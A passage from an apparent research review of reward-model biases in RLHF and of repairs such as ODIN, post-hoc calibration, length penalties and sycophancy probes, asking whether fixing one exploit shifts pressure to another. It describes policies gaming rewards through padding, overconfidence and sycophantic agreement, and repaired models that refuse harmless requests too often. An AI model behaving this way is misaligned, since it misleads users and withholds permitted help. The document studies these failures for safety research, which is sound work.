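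Displacement would appear in these tests if a repair for one feature strengthened the reward model's preference for another. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had most of what they needed to look for this. They tested four reward models on length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any marks left by rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair.

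The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The repair, counterfactual data augmentation, added training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to show the unwanted feature. Each repair used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, and the repairs for structure and jargon also included some ordinary examples. The table shows how much each repair changed the reward model's disagreement with people on the targeted feature, in percentage points.

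| Feature repaired | Change in disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Each of the two increases came from a repair aimed at that same feature, so neither is a case of displacement. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, because the unrepaired models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did and structured answers about as often as people did. Both intervals include zero, so the increases may also be noise. One run combined the examples for length, jargon and vagueness and improved all three, though jargon and vagueness improved slightly less than they did with separate repairs.

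The paper does not report how repairing one feature affected the other four. The test pairs for all five already existed, so scoring every repaired model on every feature would have taken little extra work. The study shows that a few hundred examples can reduce a targeted bias, but it does not test for displacement.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct comparison in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers that contained a formatting pattern, removed only that pattern, and recorded how often a reward model scored the original higher. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. The models they tested included FsfairX and OffsetBias. Other researchers had made OffsetBias by fine-tuning FsfairX on data meant to counter several biases, none related to formatting.

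| Pattern | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The preference for lists grew by 15.5 points, as displacement predicts. With 200 pairs per pattern, that increase is too large to attribute to chance. Most of the other preferences moved closer to 50%, including the strong preference for bold text. The repair changed the model's preferences for several features it did not target, in no consistent direction. There was no second copy of FsfairX fine-tuned on ordinary data for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the debiasing examples and how much from further training of any kind.

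The survey by Lamparth and colleagues includes a stronger case, in which one group reweighted its training pairs to improve a reward model's performance on a benchmark that separates style from substance. On one set of safety questions, where the better answer also had the favoured style, the retrained model's accuracy fell by 44 points. The group traced the drop to pairs it had given less weight, in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The repaired model had become more favourable to refusing harmless requests. The repair may have displaced the exploit onto refusals, or it may have removed a preference for length that was partly justified. Nobody trained a policy on the model to test these explanations.

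Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create a bias. After they removed every pair containing lists from a training set, a reward model fitted to the remaining pairs scored answers with lists higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list version won raised this to 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so the smallest addition was about 100 pairs or fewer.

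Repair datasets are often larger than that. A few hundred synthetic examples written by one language model could easily share an accidental pattern, such as a stock opening phrase, and teach the reward model a new preference. None of these studies tested for this, but it is a reasonable concern because so little data is needed.

The same researchers trained policies on the reward models they had deliberately biased. The policies used more of the favoured formatting, and the increase was larger with training methods that kept sampling new answers from the current policy than with training on one fixed batch. So policies can pick up a formatting bias from a reward model, though this bias came from planted data, not from a repair.

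Their own repair adapted *ODIN*'s two-output design to formatting. When applied to both bold text and lists, it reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with accuracy close to the unrepaired model's. They also repaired each format separately, but reported only the preference for the format they had repaired. Deleting all training pairs that contained either format also removed the biases, but discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories they tested.

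### A length repair that passed one test and failed another

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct scores after the reward model has produced them. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve of score against length, using scored answers to many prompts. At each length, the fit gives most weight to answers of similar length and discounts outliers. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

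The method assumes that average true quality is the same at every answer length. If longer answers are somewhat better on average, the curve includes part of their real advantage and the calibration removes it.

Huang and colleagues report that calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with larger gains for models that had a stronger length bias. They also trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by calibrated scores. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the length-controlled win rate was roughly 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncalibrated scores.

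Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues, using best-of-64 on answers from a small language model. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration worked as designed by its own measure, reducing the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so its selection depends on the correlation among the 64 answers to that prompt. This correlation can remain when the pooled correlation disappears. Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each. The first asks for a definition and gets short answers, and the second asks for an essay and gets long ones. The reward model happens to give both essays higher scores.

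| Prompt | Words | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 100 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Definition | 200 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Essay | 300 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Essay | 400 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The best straight line through the four original scores rises by 0.9 points per 100 words, and the calibration subtracts that amount, which makes the pooled correlation between length and calibrated score exactly zero. But most of the original slope came from the difference between the prompts. Within each prompt, the longer answer originally scored only 0.5 points higher, so subtracting 0.9 leaves it 0.4 points lower. Best-of-2 chose the longer answer to each prompt before the calibration and the shorter one afterwards.

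Something similar happened in the re-test. The next table gives the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate of the answers each repaired model chose against those the unrepaired model chose. The probe is the direction-removal method described above.

| Reward model | Correlation, no repair | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
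|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

All three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The mean absolute within-prompt correlation across the five models rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. These correlations are modest, and the calibration did reduce the bias of the DeBERTa model, which had the strongest correlation. The win rates moved by less than two points.

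On maths problems, the calibration left all five models favouring longer answers, the opposite of its effect on AlpacaEval. This may be because harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores. The pooled slope of score against length would then be negative, and subtracting it would reward length. The share of problems for which best-of-64 chose a correct solution fell by 3.6 percentage points for the AllenAI model and changed by 0.6 points or less for the others.

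The within-prompt correlation is a better diagnostic for best-of-n than the pooled one, but neither predicted the results well. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest correlation in the table and still won slightly more than half its comparisons. The probe reduced the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, yet the resulting win rate, 46.2%, was the lowest. Either length carried useful information for that model or the probe also removed something else.

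Several features of the re-test favour the probe. Fein and Lamparth, who invented the probe, are lead authors of both papers, and both report this same experiment, so it counts as one result. They ran the calibration at its default strength, although that strength is adjustable. The probe's gain in maths accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8% on average, came entirely from the DeBERTa model. The re-test also used best-of-64 selection rather than DPO training, where Huang and colleagues saw clear gains.

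The re-test shows that a repair can pass the check it was built to pass but reverse the bias when the reward model selects answers. It cannot show whether the losses came from displacement to another exploit or from overcorrecting length, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence, flattery or any other off-target feature in the selected answers.

### What 30 published repairs measured

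Lamparth and colleagues could not certify any of the 30 published repairs in their survey, because none reported both the change in quality and the changes in off-target features on an optimized policy's answers.

In five of the 30, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the calibration and the probe, the evidence comes from the re-test above, not the original papers. Another twelve measured an optimized policy and reported better quality, but did not track a stated list of off-target features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on quality. Most compared systems that also differed in other ways, and one measured flattery in the selected answers but not their quality.

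Besides quality, two of the twelve works reported answer length, and a third reported length and refusals. In that third work, the repaired reward model chose refusals to harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than the unrepaired one at every value of n. This is a small side effect of the kind the survey recommends looking for.

The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the repairs failed. It applies a standard proposed in 2026 to older papers. The twelve papers that reported better quality provide evidence against a net loss, at least on the measures they used. Lamparth's group would reply that one quality measure can miss a loss elsewhere.

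A reward model's score on a fixed test partly predicts the quality of a policy optimized against it. In the most systematic check identified in the survey, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of its policy was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of noticeably different quality. Such a test is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but less useful for judging a repair that changes accuracy by a point or two.

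None of the 30 works measured how confident the optimized policy's answers sounded, the omission most relevant to the worry about subtler exploits.

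## Training experiments that penalize length or overconfidence

Several groups that proposed fixes for length bias also trained policies on the repaired rewards and compared the answers. Their results support the view that a patch can remove an exploit and leave users better off. But in a small training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made answers shorter, slightly more confident and much less accurate.

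### How much of the reward gain was length

Researchers had long noticed that policies write longer answers after RLHF, and most had dismissed this as an artifact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical forum answers (Stack), and automatically generated dialogue pairs (RLCD). Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

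To separate length from other causes of higher scores, one study sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token bands by length and compared the average scores within each band. Length explains almost none of the gain within a band. These within-band gains made up 53% of the total gain in score on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. Tripling the KL weight, which kept the two sets of answers closer, raised it to 15%.

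The researchers then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. The table shows how often language-model judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

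The judges may favour length, but that can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT, answers from the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens, yet they won more often than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Training on length alone must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers, since repetitive padding would have taken it further from the starting model. Penalizing length may therefore also remove other qualities that the judges like.

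The paper's own patches worked poorly. A length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut average length from 94 to 72 tokens, still above the starting 59, but the judges preferred the unpenalized policy 56% of the time. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

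### Splitting the score in two

Later methods tried to remove length from the reward while preserving more of what else it measured. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 560 million. They added random noise to the small model's input, which blurred the text's meaning but left its length intact. The two models fit the comparisons jointly, so the small one could account for crude patterns and leave the large one to learn the rest. PPO then used only the large model. The method doesn't specify which patterns to remove, so the small model might also absorb other crude cues, which would make this a broader patch than a length penalty.

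*ODIN* needs only one reward model with two outputs, a quality score and a length score. The sum of the two has to predict which answer the raters preferred, and training also minimizes

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

The correlations are computed over all the answers in a training batch. The expression reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score doesn't correlate with length at all. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, which encourages them to use different parts of the model's representation of the answer. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. Chen and Zhu's group preferred this to a penalty partly because the relationship between score and length can keep changing as the policy's answers change.

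They tested the method on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using 22,065 comparisons from a public dataset. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy on held-out comparisons slipped from 70.1% to 69.2%. To judge the trained policies, GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's. The group used

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts

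The best policies trained on the quality score outperformed the best from each competing method at every average length from 210 tokens up, although the competing runs had a larger tuning budget. The researchers gave little weight to results at shorter lengths, because the starting model averaged 220 tokens and answers below 210 might be worse.

Eight college students also compared answers of similar length, and preferred those from *ODIN* to those from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Their guidelines covered fit with the user's intent, clarity and precision, directness and relevance, and brevity. None of these criteria directly covers whether the answer is true, and an overconfident answer can do well on most of them. The closest check for off-target effects was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test. Policies trained on the quality score got about 34.6%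 right, up to one percentage point more than those trained on the ordinary reward model, and the starting model got 32.7%.

### Corrections that depend on the prompt or the length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that *ODIN* removes too much. People want more detail for some questions than for others, so a reward that ignores length will be wrong about some of them. Their reward model keeps both scores and adds a third output that reads only the prompt and sets the weight on length:

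score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

On WebGPT comparisons, this adaptive model predicted the raters' choices 63.2% of the time, against 62.2% for an unrepaired model and 57.9% for *ODIN*. The group then trained Vicuna-7B with PPO on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the unrepaired model, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. The adaptive policy averaged 228 tokens, won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. The *ODIN* policy averaged 206 tokens, won 28% and lost 31%. A policy trained on comparisons balanced for length averaged 125 tokens, won 25% and lost 45%.

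The result for *ODIN* looks worse than the one its designers reported, but the two groups measured it differently. Chen and Zhu's group compared policies of equal length, whereas Bu and colleagues compared policies at whatever length training produced and didn't correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. Given that preference, *ODIN* may have made a gain by nearly matching a policy that writes 55 more tokens. The three-way comparison suggests that pushing length well below the starting model's 198 tokens lowers quality. Bu and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that some combinations of model and data produced no length exploitation, so a developer may be patching a fault that a given policy doesn't have.

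Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, dispute the assumption behind a fixed per-token length penalty, that each extra token adds the same undeserved bonus to the score. They trained a small model to predict the reward model's score from length alone, and found that the bonus grew steadily up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A constant penalty per token is therefore too small for short answers and too large for long ones, at least for that reward model. Their method alternates every eight steps between refitting this curve and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with it.

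The repaired reward model relabeled 8,000 comparisons, which were then used to train policies with DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rate is against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations, and IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Reward used for labels | Tokens | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | IFEval |
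|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 254 | 58.6% | 4.44 | 17.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 4.23 | 16.6% |
| *ODIN* | 244 | 58.9% | 4.53 | 18.6% |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2% | 4.82 | 19.0% |

With the fitted curve, answers were 80 tokens shorter and improved on all three measures. On a second model, Gemma2-9B, the win rate rose by about two points, and the other two test scores also rose. IFEval is useful here because it doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but a gain of 1.6 points is small. These are single training runs without error bars.

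Both papers report reward model accuracy separately for pairs where raters preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The percentages below combine the two accuracies to show approximately how often each reward model scored the longer answer higher.

| Test set and model | Raters chose the longer answer | No repair | *ODIN* | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*, Vicuna-7B | 66% | 78% | 73% | not tested |
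| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | 58% | 69% | 63% | 54% |

*ODIN* brought the correlation between score and length almost to zero, but its quality score still favoured the longer answer more often than the raters did. The correlation is measured across answers to different prompts, so a low value doesn't rule out a preference for length between two answers to the same prompt, as the re-test of post-hoc calibration also found. The fitted curve came within four points of the raters on both models. Matching the raters is the right target only if they prefer longer answers for good reasons, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how far they do.

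Together, these runs are evidence against net loss. Three groups trained policies with 7 to 9 billion parameters and got shorter answers that judges rated at least as highly. But almost all the judges were language models, and a judge that favours a confident tone would miss or even reward a shift toward overconfidence. Policies that had replaced some padding with overconfidence could therefore have produced the same results.

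### A length penalty with confidence measured

Lamparth and colleagues looked for that swap directly. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, for 600 steps on general instructions, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0 (no penalty), 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

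They measured length on 50 held-out instructions, with four answers to each. The other measures came from question sets that the policies had not trained on:

- Multiple-choice accuracy comes from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The model replies with a single letter.
- Open-question accuracy comes from 1,000 TriviaQA questions, for which the model has to supply the answer itself. A language model checks it against the reference answer.
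- Verbalized confidence is the average probability that the model states for its own TriviaQA answers.
- Calibration error compares stated confidence with accuracy. It sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between the two across bands.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information.
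- The flip rate measures one kind of sycophancy. It is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user pushes back.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | 95% interval at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 | 161 to 179 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.52 |
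| Verbalized confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Flip rate | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Only the penalty differed between the settings, so it caused the changes at λ = 8. The published repairs lacked this kind of comparison, with paired runs and off-target measurements on the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because an off-target feature changed and accuracy fell.

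The length penalty had no reliable effect on sycophancy. The researchers had found that short answers correlated with siding with the user, which suggests that a length penalty should increase sycophancy, but caving under pushback is a different behaviour from siding with someone in a story. They think the starting model's flip rate was already so high that it had little room to rise. That explanation seems weak, as a rate of 0.58 could still rise a long way.

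### Mostly a loss of accuracy

The penalized policy became more overconfident mainly because it grew less accurate. Its TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while its verbalized confidence rose by only 4. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that increase came from the lower accuracy.

AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, which supports this reading. If the policy had only inflated its stated probabilities by some fixed rule, the order of its answers by confidence would not have changed, and neither would AUROC. Instead, the policy became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

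Accuracy clearly fell on average, but four runs are too few to tell whether a typical run loses 5 points or 25. The interval at λ = 8 spans 0.29 to 0.52, while the random choice of 1,000 questions would move one run's accuracy by only about 3 points either way. Most of the interval's width must come from differences between the runs, so some may have lost far more accuracy than others.

The strength of the penalty also matters. There was little length exploitation to patch in this experiment. Unpenalized training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers cut off every training answer at 256. At λ = 4, the penalty returned answers to about their starting length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from noise. At λ = 8, it pushed answers 22 tokens below their starting length, and clear damage appeared. Lamparth and colleagues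 regard λ = 4 as an intermediate case that more seeds might have shown to be harmful. The data fit equally well with another explanation, that the penalty does little harm until it pushes answers below their starting length.

The penalty at λ = 8 was very strong. Answers averaged 34 tokens shorter with the penalty than without it, and a difference of that size gave the shorter answer a 2.7-point advantage from the penalty. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would choose an answer that it scored 2.7 points higher 94% of the time.

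The experiment provides little evidence about everyday answer quality, because the researchers treated factual accuracy on open questions as what users care about and had no one compare how the trained policies answered ordinary instructions. It also had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would notice the change. It does show that a common check can miss the change, since accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, stayed flat throughout. *ODIN* also used multiple-choice questions to test truthfulness.

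### Did pressure move, or did short answers lose something?

In Lamparth and colleagues' explanation of the result, the reward model scores confident wording higher, so when the penalty reduces the reward for length, the policy gets reward through confidence instead. A simpler explanation is that hedges take up tokens, so a policy penalized for length drops "I'm not certain, but" along with other text, including reasoning that helped it get the answer right.

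In an idealized calculation, a length penalty raises confidence whenever confident answers tend to be shorter. The size of the rise doesn't depend on how much the reward model favours confidence, and would be the same if it gave no credit for confidence at all. This favours the plainer explanation, or at least doesn't require that the model has shifted to exploiting a preference for confidence.

But dropped reasoning is a weaker explanation for the lower TriviaQA accuracy than it might seem. That test asks for one answer and one probability, which probably leaves little text to cut. The researchers report length only for the general instructions, so the table doesn't show whether the TriviaQA replies got shorter. The policy may instead have learned to answer hastily on longer tasks and carried that habit over to TriviaQA. More refusals could also lower accuracy, since a grader would mark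 them as wrong. The researchers did not count refusals but think an increase unlikely. The rise in confidence is also evidence against an increase, since a model that declines to answer has little reason to state a high probability.

Their appendix includes the starting model, the unpenalized runs and two strengths of penalty, but no run that shortens answers by any other means. Such a run could reverse the length-only experiment of Singhal and colleagues. It would use the same starting model and KL penalty, but replace the reward model with a length penalty alone. A researcher would adjust the length penalty until answers averaged 170 tokens, then repeat the TriviaQA measurements.

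If confidence rose and accuracy fell without the reward model by as much as they did at λ = 8, brevity alone would explain the result. If both stayed near their starting levels, the reward model's preferences would have to be part of the cause, and describing the effect as redirected pressure would be justified. An intermediate result would measure how much each contributed. The run needs no new data and takes less compute than the original experiment because it leaves out the reward model.

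Lamparth and colleagues propose a different check, regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence among the policy's own answers, with length held fixed. This would show whether the reward model scores more confident answers higher, but not whether this preference caused the rise, because the arithmetic above produces a rise either way. Counting hedges in the policies' answers to the general instructions, with and without the penalty, would also help, since the TriviaQA probabilities only indirectly reflect the tone of ordinary answers.

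Users get the same worse answers under either explanation, but the fixes differ. If brevity is the cause, a developer can weaken the penalty, stop applying it once answers are as short as the starting model's, or exempt hedges from the token count. If the cause is the reward model's bias toward confident answers, the developer also has to fix that bias, and may then find another feature that the reward model scores too highly.

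### Refusals after a length penalty

The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so its correlations may not hold for larger models. Lamparth and colleagues point to Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a different reward model. The penalized policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues identified the remaining exploit as over-cautious refusals of requests the policy should answer.

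Lamparth and colleagues see this as further evidence that optimization pressure shifts to a feature the penalty doesn't cover, but it is weaker than their own evidence. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare their frequency with an unpenalized policy's, so the refusals might have appeared without the penalty. Gao and colleagues also found a late decline in quality when they optimized hard against an imperfect reward model with no patch.

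If the penalty did cause the refusals, this case goes against the idea that exploits become subtler, because users notice a refusal at once but can easily overlook padding. One experiment made the policy overconfident, while the other made it too cautious. A length penalty favours both unhedged assertions and refusals because both are short. Which of them a policy adopts probably depends on its initial behaviour and on what the reward model scores well.

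Some evidence suggests that RLHF makes models more assertive even without a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and colleagues (2024), which found higher ratings for assertiveness after training that kept sampling from the current policy, though the models it compared also differed in other ways. The unpenalized runs on the 3-billion-parameter policy showed no similar rise, but they were much shorter and measured stated probabilities rather than assertive tone. In a longer run, the unpatched policy might also become overconfident, and the penalty would then account for less of the difference.

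### Penalizing overconfidence instead

A developer could patch overconfidence directly, and the case for doing so is well supported. Leng and colleagues (2025) and Fein and colleagues both report that reward models score answers higher when they state confidence and score correct answers lower when they hedge. A patch would lower the scores of confident wrong answers or stop the reward model from responding to confidence at all.

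The same arithmetic that makes a length penalty raise confidence predicts that a patch against confidence will lengthen answers. The covariance between two features is the same in either direction. In the earlier worked example where confident answers tend to be shorter, the policy trained on all three terms had a mean length of 0.7, confidence of 0.5 and quality of 1.2. Removing the confidence term instead of the length term gives

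- length: 1 + 0.2 = 1.2
- confidence: −0.5 + 0 = −0.5
- quality: 0.2 + 1 = 1.2

Quality is unchanged, but overconfidence disappears and padding returns, so in this case the patch replaces a subtle exploit with a more visible one. Removing both terms lowers quality to 1.0 at the same β, but raises it to 1.55 if the developer lowers β to keep the KL distance at 1.2. Whether repairing length and confidence together improves quality therefore depends on how hard the developer optimizes the policy.

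Anyone who trains a policy against overconfidence would therefore need to report its response length as well as its calibration. They would also need to report how often it refuses, since declining to answer is the simplest way to avoid being confidently wrong, and how often it hedges on questions it gets right. A policy that attached "I'm not sure" to every answer would lower its average confidence without helping users decide which answers to trust. AUROC would reveal this problem, unlike average confidence.

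## Training experiments that target sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to measure than answer length, because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and praise is a fault only when the work doesn't deserve it. Developers therefore train against something they can measure, most often open agreement with an opinion the user has stated. Open agreement is fairly easy to reduce, but the effect on other forms of flattery is much less clear. Several patches have also made models less likely to agree with users who are right.

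### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. They turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false claims. For instance, a film review labelled positive could become the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, or the false claim that it is not. Each prompt introduces an invented professor who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, then asks the model whether it agrees, and the correct reply depends only on whether the claim is true.

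The researchers also had to remove claims that a model couldn't judge. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, the correct replies look random to it, and it may learn to answer at random. They therefore tested each model on 100,000 prompts without the professor's opinion and discarded those it got wrong. They mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained for 1,000 steps.

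On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, the patched models gave the user's stated view 4.7% to 10.0% less often, depending on the model. The researchers also tested prompts in which the user endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the patch, the larger models rejected these sums when asked neutrally but tended to accept them when the user did. After the patch, they rejected them almost every time, but the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead accepted all of them. Wei and colleagues suspect that the smallest model had only been guessing during the filtering step, so the filter kept claims the model didn't understand.

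The researchers looked for side effects, mainly in general ability. Scores on two broad benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points, no more than they would with extra rounds of ordinary instruction training. With the user's biography deleted, the models answered the opinion questions about the same way before and after the patch, so the patch had changed how they responded to the user and not their own views.

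But every sycophancy test was multiple choice, so a patched model that rejected the sum and then praised the professor's curiosity would have scored perfectly. The tests also did not check whether patched models still agreed with users who stated correct sums, because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize a correct sum even when nobody offered an opinion. That omission matters because the professor in the training data is right only by chance, while real users are usually right more often.

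### Penalizing flattery in the reward

A patch can also act on the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic answers from others. They then subtracted the probe's output S from the reward model's score R:

patched score = R − λ × S

They set λ by generating 32 answers about each poem in a set and comparing how much the original reward and the penalty varied among the answers. The penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward, so the reward still counted for more.

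A language model gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times: with no hint of the user's view, after the user claimed to like the poem, and after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback after each claim was more positive than the feedback with no hint. The positivity gap is how often the feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the poem, minus how often it was when the user claimed to dislike it. Best-of-n selection with the original reward widened this gap as n rose to 32, but with the patched reward the gap shrank.

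A model that praised every poem effusively, whatever the user thought of it, would have a positivity gap of about zero. If the penalty had replaced praise that follows the user's opinion with praise for everybody, the gap would still have indicated complete success. The main results can't rule this out because they track only the gap, not the overall level of praise or the quality of the feedback. The experiment also selected among answers without training a policy.

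Fein and colleagues had less success when they removed a sycophancy direction from reward models, because agreement with correct suggestions fell along with agreement with wrong ones. This is compatible with the poem finding. Liking a poem is neither correct nor incorrect, so the poem test could not detect a loss of justified agreement.

### Agreement that doesn't look like agreement

Both patches target responses to a stated opinion, but many user requests don't contain one. Someone who asks how to reheat rice left out overnight, for example, has not claimed that it will be safe. A model can avoid every false statement and still sycophantically go along with the user's plan by explaining how to reheat the rice thoroughly.

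In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ELEPHANT, a test for social sycophancy, which they define as protecting the user's face too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to keep up in company. A model can protect it too much by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. The researchers asked eight models 3,027 personal advice questions that already had human answers, then had GPT-4o label the replies. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

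| Behaviour in the reply | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping, not changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The models sided with the writer an average of 42% of the time (range 18% to 65%) on Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be at fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human answers are a comparison, not a standard of correctness. Strangers on an advice forum may be too blunt.

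A model's results on tests of open agreement seem to predict these behaviours poorly. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in this study but the most sycophantic in an earlier one that used questions with checkable answers. It is therefore risky to conclude from tests like Wei's that sycophancy has been fixed, though a comparison between different models can't show that patching one form increases the other.

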